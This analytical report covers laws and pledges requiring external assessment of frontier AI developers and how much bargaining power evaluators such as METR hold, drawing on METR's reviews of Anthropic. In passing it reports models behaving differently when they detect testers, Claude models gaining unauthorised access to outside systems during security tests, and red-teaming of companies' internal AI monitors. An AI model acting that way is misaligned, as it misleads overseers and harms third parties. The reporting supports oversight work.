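# Legal mandates for external assessment of frontier AI and the bargaining position of evaluators

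## The developers, the assessors and the rules that now connect them

In an external assessment of frontier AI, people outside an AI company examine its most capable models or how it handles their dangers. For most of the field's short history, companies underwent these assessments only when they chose to. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice under which makers of the most advanced models bring in outside evaluators, with some exemptions. A year later Illinois enacted a law requiring a yearly independent audit, and members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would go further. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors.

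*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by researchers at universities, institutes and companies, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside reviews could reduce the conflicts of interest that arise when a company reviews itself. How much outside reviews reduce those conflicts depends on who hires the assessor. A law can require an outside assessment and still let the assessed company pick the assessor, settle the terms and pay the fee, and most of the new rules leave those choices with the company. These rules might still give assessors more power to refuse bad terms and report bad results, or they might only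 give legal force to the developer's own choice of assessor.

### The developers

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX). Lawmakers needed a threshold that companies could apply to themselves, so they chose the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act applies its stricter duties above 10^25 operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that threshold. The American laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

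They then add a size test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent more than $10 billion.

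These tests cover different companies. A laboratory that earned $200 million over three years while spending $2 billion would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law. A laboratory with no sales would not need an audit under either, however much it spent on training. The federal bill lets the Commerce Department official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them.

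Most of the American rules depend on the frontier AI framework, a set of protocols that the developer writes and publishes for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Illinois and the federal bill define that risk in nearly the same words: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The federal text adds cyber weapons. The framework that Anthropic published to comply with California's law covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sets out capability tiers for models and describes how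 the company protects its model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model.

### The assessors

"Assessor" here means any outside body that evaluates, audits or verifies a developer or its models. These bodies come from quite different trades.

Some assessors are non-profits, including METR and Transluce. METR, a research organisation in California, measures the length and complexity of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Transluce studies how models behave under test. Specialist firms sell similar services. Irregular tests models' hacking ability, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1.

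Accounting and consulting firms come from the older business of checking companies' controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines the AIUC-1 certificate, which involves quarterly retesting, with a SOC 2 examination, a standard report on a company's security controls. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a stake in the market. But Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators know model behaviour and attack scenarios, that assurance professionals know governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

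Governments assess models too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes a voluntary US framework that gives the White House up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration went over its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. A government that dislikes what it finds can also restrict a model, and no private assessor has comparable power. According to Fortune, in June the administration put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before letting them return.

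Two other types of assessor have been proposed but do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves.

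### What an assessor can be asked to do

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test every new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. Running that test is a *model evaluation*. Checking whether the developer ran the test and respected the limit is a *compliance audit*. Judging whether the test and the limit are good enough is an *adequacy assessment*.

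Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a study in which Transluce researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they matter to evaluators because a model that recognises its testers may behave differently for everyone else.

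*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) uses the term "compliance review" for a compliance audit, in which an independent party assesses whether a company complies with its safety framework. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews. The Illinois law requires the same type of audit. The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. An auditor can therefore pass a developer with a weak framework, provided the developer followed it.

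The clearest example of an adequacy assessment is in the proposed FRONTIER Act, under which IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to weigh benefits against risks, and no agreed method exists for doing so.

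Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary, provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Those reports include the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to an independent review when both the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company deems its report "significantly redacted".

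The choice among these tasks affects how easily a developer can dispute a bad result. A compliance auditor has a written text to compare with the facts. Evaluators and adequacy assessors have less settled standards to work from. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and it finds little agreement on which risks are key.

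### Choosing, paying and walking away

In a developer-pays arrangement, the assessed company selects the assessor and pays its fee. Anthropic supplied a prominent example in September 2026. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. A week later, the company chose Accenture, a consulting firm (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The terms Amodei described are generous by the field's standards, but it was up to the developer whether to offer them.

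An assessor's ability to get more than such an offer depends on its bargaining position, meaning what it can insist on given what each side would lose without an agreement. A party's outside option is the best it can do if the deal fails. An evaluator with plenty of other clients can turn down a contract that lets the developer edit the report, but this is harder for one whose research depends on access to a single company's unreleased models. The developer can look for another assessor or, where no law applies, go without one. A mandate, meaning a legal duty to undergo external assessment or a code accepted as a way of meeting that duty, removes the option of going without but may leave the developer's other choices unchanged.

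### The instruments

Six instruments now deal with external assessment in the EU and the United States. They differ a good deal in legal force, and two of the laws require only disclosure.

| Instrument | Legal status | Key dates | Who is covered | Outside assessment asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Safety and Security chapter) | Voluntary code; signatories can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Published 10 July 2025; Commission can enforce the Act's duties from 2 August 2026 | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | Model evaluation, with exemptions |
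| California SB 53 | Law in force | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None; developers disclose how they use third parties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, not yet in effect | Enacted 19 December 2025; amendment signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California | None; disclosure, as in California |
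| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Law; audit duty not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committees | Introduced 23 July 2026; audits would start one year after enactment, adequacy assessments one year after the first IVO able to take on work is licensed | Models above 10^26 operations. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; ongoing adequacy assessment for very large ones |
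| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors to be hired by 31 December 2026 | Six signatory companies | A check on whether safety controls work |

The EU Code counts as a mandate here, although signing it is voluntary, because compliance with the AI Act is compulsory and the European Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way of demonstrating compliance (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part relevant to external assessment. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

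The trend in the American states is less clear. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan recount in *The new frontier* that New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, but an amendment aligned the two within months. Legislators in both states had dropped audit clauses from earlier drafts, so Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require developers to hire an assessor, starting in 2028.

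The FRONTIER Act would extend that duty nationwide. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its text comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI backs the bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads its six sponsors, who come from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they want uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a status record from September, shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

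The accord has moved faster but has less legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page text that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU Code but not the accord.

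The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The order is odd, since an auditor could arrive a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

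## What evaluators obtain while developers are free to refuse

A mandate strengthens an evaluator only if it secures more than the evaluator could get by asking. METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of what an evaluator can get that way. In about a year, METR went from reading drafts of a single report to working in the company's offices, though no statute entitled it to any of this access. It published a good deal of criticism during that year.

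### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts and answered a checklist of assurances, but METR could not publish the answers. METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

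METR (2026) had more information in March, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR gave its own view of the redactions. METR also used its existing measurements of the model's abilities, which it had collected for other purposes and without needing Anthropic's report. According to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its publications, it also reported that month on a staff member who had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

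Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its review in anticipation of them. METR then published both versions, each with an appendix on how they differed. So an evaluator with no legal powers got a developer to rework its published reasoning, which is a smaller concession than delaying a model or changing a safeguard.

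Google, Meta and OpenAI also cooperated, joining Anthropic in a pilot exercise on the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### The October review and the unused veto

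METR's October 2026 review covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. The terms heavily favoured Anthropic, which could redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

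It did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company, mostly to wording, and altered none of their conclusions.

Those conclusions were unflattering. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

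Only an evaluator with private access could make the last of these criticisms, and Anthropic did not block it. But reviewers who know that a company can veto a draft may soften it before anyone asks, and outsiders cannot see this happen. The bluntness of this review makes heavy softening unlikely. It would also have been hard for Anthropic to block the review, because it had announced five days earlier that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The reviewers had agreed to their terms before that announcement and expected different terms for later work.

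### The November assessment and its redactions

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company wanted to be publicly accountable but said it could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could no longer veto what they published. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions, however.

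METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and METR used most of them for data analysis.

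METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

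Because the range is so wide, a reader would want to see the other evidence that persuaded METR, but most of it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, given that the assessment was about dangerous acceleration, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same one. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much each motive contributed.

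METR had negotiated some protection against this. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets side by side. In the public August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied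 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but said Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the policy's threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's point about July, and the timing alone does not show that METR's review prompted the statement.

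Heavy redaction causes problems even when the evaluator is competent and honest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in September that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence so they can debate it. Otherwise they must decide whether to trust METR's judgement, and a developer that dislikes a finding can reply that it interprets the same hidden data differently.

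### OpenAI and the people who talk to evaluators

METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 also had redactions. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was left out, including details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions or the tone, and thought it reasonable for the company to review a public document that was not intended as a formal instrument of oversight. A legally required audit would be such an instrument, so Sato's reasoning would not justify letting the company review it.

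Evaluators also depend on employees who will explain what the documents mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

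The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The public record does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, including secrets given to an evaluator it trusts. Whoever is right, employees who watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, and the evaluator will not know what they left out. METR continued to publish work on the company after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from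 Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had found new vulnerabilities.

### Who pays the evaluators

Developers choose METR as an evaluator but, unlike in the usual arrangement, do not pay it. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. METR says independent funding is crucial to pursuing the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

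With that money, METR can pay its staff even if it loses a developer's goodwill. But it still relies on developers for things that money can't easily replace. It discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, and during the autumn engagement its team worked in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

Commercial assessors such as Schellman and Accenture have chosen instead to rely on clients' fees. They can hire without waiting for donors, and a firm with hundreds of clients may be able to lose any one of them without much harm. But they have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy other services.

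Anthropic has published its own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large evaluator could take a substantial fee and still pass the financial test, since the fee would be a small part of its revenue. The operational test is harder to apply because nobody can study a developer's internal data without the developer's systems, so every evaluator with deep access depends on the company operationally while the work lasts.

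### The developers' case for discretion

Developers defend their control over these arrangements on practical grounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest statement of this defense and describes practice among the Forum's members, all of them AI developers. It does not cover regulatory compliance assessments, so it is not an argument against mandates themselves.

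The Forum describes several jobs that outside assessors can do. They may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, apply independent methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, or supply expertise that the company lacks, such as in biology. A targeted check may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous capability threshold, while one near or past a threshold might also benefit from independent testing. The Forum therefore says developers should bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

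It adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, that assessors' methods vary in quality, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. A developer has to choose assessors carefully and should share only the minimum information necessary, and only with those who have shown that they can protect it. The Forum regards outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a substitute, because internal teams know their systems best.

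An evaluator that holds the internal data of several competing laboratories is an obvious target for attackers, and a recent incident lends the security point some support. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

These are good reasons for someone to decide when an assessment happens, how deep it goes and who is fit to carry it out, but weaker reasons for the developer to be the one deciding. A public body could vet assessors' security, for example. The developer's strongest claim is that it alone knows, early enough, how close a model is to a threshold. But that distance is often disputed, as when METR and Anthropic differed over the company's warning threshold. If the depth of outside scrutiny depends on the developer's estimate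 of the danger, an estimate that is too low also makes it less likely that anyone will correct it.

The Forum acknowledges that the lighter options are limited, because documents describe how safeguards are meant to work and may not reflect how they work in operation, and because reviewers without hands-on testing can't match the depth of a dedicated attack. METR's October review, based on one internal report, had that limitation, while the red-teaming exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

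### Where the leverage comes from, and where it stops

Developers have agreed to all this mainly because it benefits their reputation. Anthropic wants the public to believe claims whose evidence it will not publish, so it needs an outside evaluator to support them, and the support of one that could never disagree would be worth little. This gives METR some protection. Each critical review makes its agreement on other points more valuable to the company, and suppressing one would undo much of the benefit of inviting METR in. Joint exercises such as the four-company pilot probably add to the pressure to participate, because a laboratory that stays out is conspicuous.

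Outside scrutiny can be useful before the evaluator begins work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

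Skill gives evaluators a second kind of leverage. The Forum names METR for its methods of testing autonomous research ability and Apollo Research for its work on detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. While few groups can do such work, a developer that falls out with one cannot easily find a credible replacement.

The threat to publish seems to have given evaluators more leverage than the threat to decline work. METR's criticism in May led Anthropic to plan changes to its report, and the November redaction notice showed every reader how much was missing. Declining is harder. METR can afford to refuse bad terms and could still test public models, but it would lose access to the internal systems and data it most wants to study.

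A developer can also walk away, and it usually loses less by doing so. This is the core of the objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a response to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside, Gyges argued.

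METR's reviews that autumn weaken the charge of dependence, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have written them. But they don't address the concern that access can be revoked. Anthropic granted the access, widened it and set the limits on publication, and it could narrow the terms again for the next report. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's proposal, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had already declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

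## When a developer must hire an assessor, and how it can avoid doing so

Anthropic could decline the British institute's test because no law required it to accept. It has signed the EU Code, but signatories choose their own evaluators and may reject any one of them. Refusing every evaluator is harder, to a degree that depends on the instrument. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, while the FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire one and enforce that duty with daily fines and court orders.

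### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Each time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also say to what extent it used third-party evaluators. A developer that hired nobody could satisfy both requirements by saying so. New York's amended RAISE Act works in much the same way. LawAI, a legal research organisation, treats both statutes as models of transparency and incident reporting.

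Disclosure can still create a duty to hire an assessor, because a large developer in California must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework says that outsiders will test every new model, the developer must hire them, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can avoid this duty by promising outside testing only where it thinks the testing would be useful, since such a promise is hard to breach. It can also amend a firm promise later if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

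In 2024, California nearly required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The requirement was part of SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two sides argued mostly about liability and the effect on openly released models, and much less about audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

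Wiener's next bill, SB 53, reached Newsom without an audit clause. Experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto supported third-party assessment in June 2025, and a version of the bill that summer required yearly audits from 2030. Technology companies had long resisted such requirements as too burdensome. Legislators removed the clause in September 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill the same month, and Newsom signed it.

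In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, also started with a requirement for yearly independent audits. They dropped it before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, so it was already gone when later negotiations brought the law close to California's. Neither state's legislature rejected the audit requirement in a separate vote, so it is hard to tell how much opposition there was to the audits themselves.

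### The accord's deadline and the blocked Senate bill

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an auditor, which California does not require. According to Stan, they promised to do three things by 31 December 2026: hire the auditor, form an internal team that monitors model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The published terms do not specify how long the engagement must last or how much of the company it must cover. Anthropic chose Accenture for safety evaluations before signing the accord, so it may have little left to do to meet the deadline.

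The accord has no penalty for noncompliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding", and Mascellino reports that Trump told journalists AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Until then, a company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that had already restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. Such pressure can influence a company, but only officials can apply it, and the accord gives an auditor nothing to enforce if a client breaks off the engagement.

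On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

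Warner promised to keep pressing for the bill, and a single objection is not a vote on its merits. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from moving quickly that month. It also reports that Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, a court order could subject OpenAI to a kind of outside check that Congress has not imposed on any company.

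### The EU Code's duty

The only duty to use external evaluators that already applies to frontier developers is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.). Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with two exemptions.

The duty to hire an external assessor applies to what the Code calls the full risk assessment. A signatory must complete this assessment before it places a model on the EU market and repeat it when certain later changes occur. Lighter tests during development do not require an external assessor. The Code may therefore never require external evaluation of a model that a company uses only internally or keeps out of Europe.

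The duty also applies to each risk separately. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people at scale. For a given model, a developer might need outside evaluators for cyberattack risk but be exempt for manipulation. Few evaluators have expertise in all four risks, so one release could require several contracts.

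The Code requires outside assessors only for model evaluations. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must also review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has complied with it, but it can do both reviews itself. For security, the Code calls for outside validation only if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate, which the signatory initially judges for itself.

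#### A similarly safe model

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model must either have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report delivered to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The signatory must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For any other model, the signatory must have access to everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters, which rules out a rival's closed model.

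The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the signatory must not know of any difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

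Suppose a developer released a flagship model in May 2025 and wants to release a smaller, cheaper one a year later. It can do so without an outside biology evaluation if the smaller model scores no better than the flagship on biology benchmarks and has equivalent safeguards, even if no outsider ever evaluated the flagship. A new flagship wouldn't normally qualify for this exemption, because companies build flagships to score higher, so the exemption mostly covers the models that least need outside evaluation.

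It is weaker against gradual change. The Code does not clearly settle whether a model that used the exemption can later serve as a reference itself. If it can, a developer could accumulate a series of small gains without an outside evaluation, because each is too minor to require one. This is harder because signatories must build in a safety margin for uncertain measurements, and because the Code asks them to read every clause in light of the goal of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

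#### A failed search

The second exemption applies when a signatory makes "early search efforts" and promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified, but still fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code gives one example of an adequate search, a public call open for 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the standard as "reasonable efforts". The Code does not use that phrase, though the AI Office may read the standard that way.

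It also sets no minimum fee or other terms that the developer must offer. A developer could hold an open call, offer a contract that no serious evaluator would sign, and report that it had found nobody. The AI Office could treat such a search as a sham, but it would have to examine the offer closely to recognize it as one.

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. An evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must also have agreed to protect it. This condition is sensible, but an evaluator that rejects a developer's confidentiality terms may no longer count as qualified, and its refusal could then help the developer claim the exemption. The Code does not specify whether this applies when the terms go well beyond protecting commercial secrets.

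A developer that cannot find an assessor can still release the model. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it must take the extra uncertainty into account. Depending on how cautious it is, it might add safeguards or simply note the uncertainty and proceed. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help in meeting the duty to hire an assessor.

#### How the clause survived, and what is known about compliance

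The Code included external testing from the start, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported. The third draft, published in March 2025, called for external risk assessments. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* records that some technology industry bodies singled out these assessments as burdensome. Industry critics also argued that the AI Act allows developers to use internal or external testing, so a code meant to explain the Act should leave external assessment voluntary.

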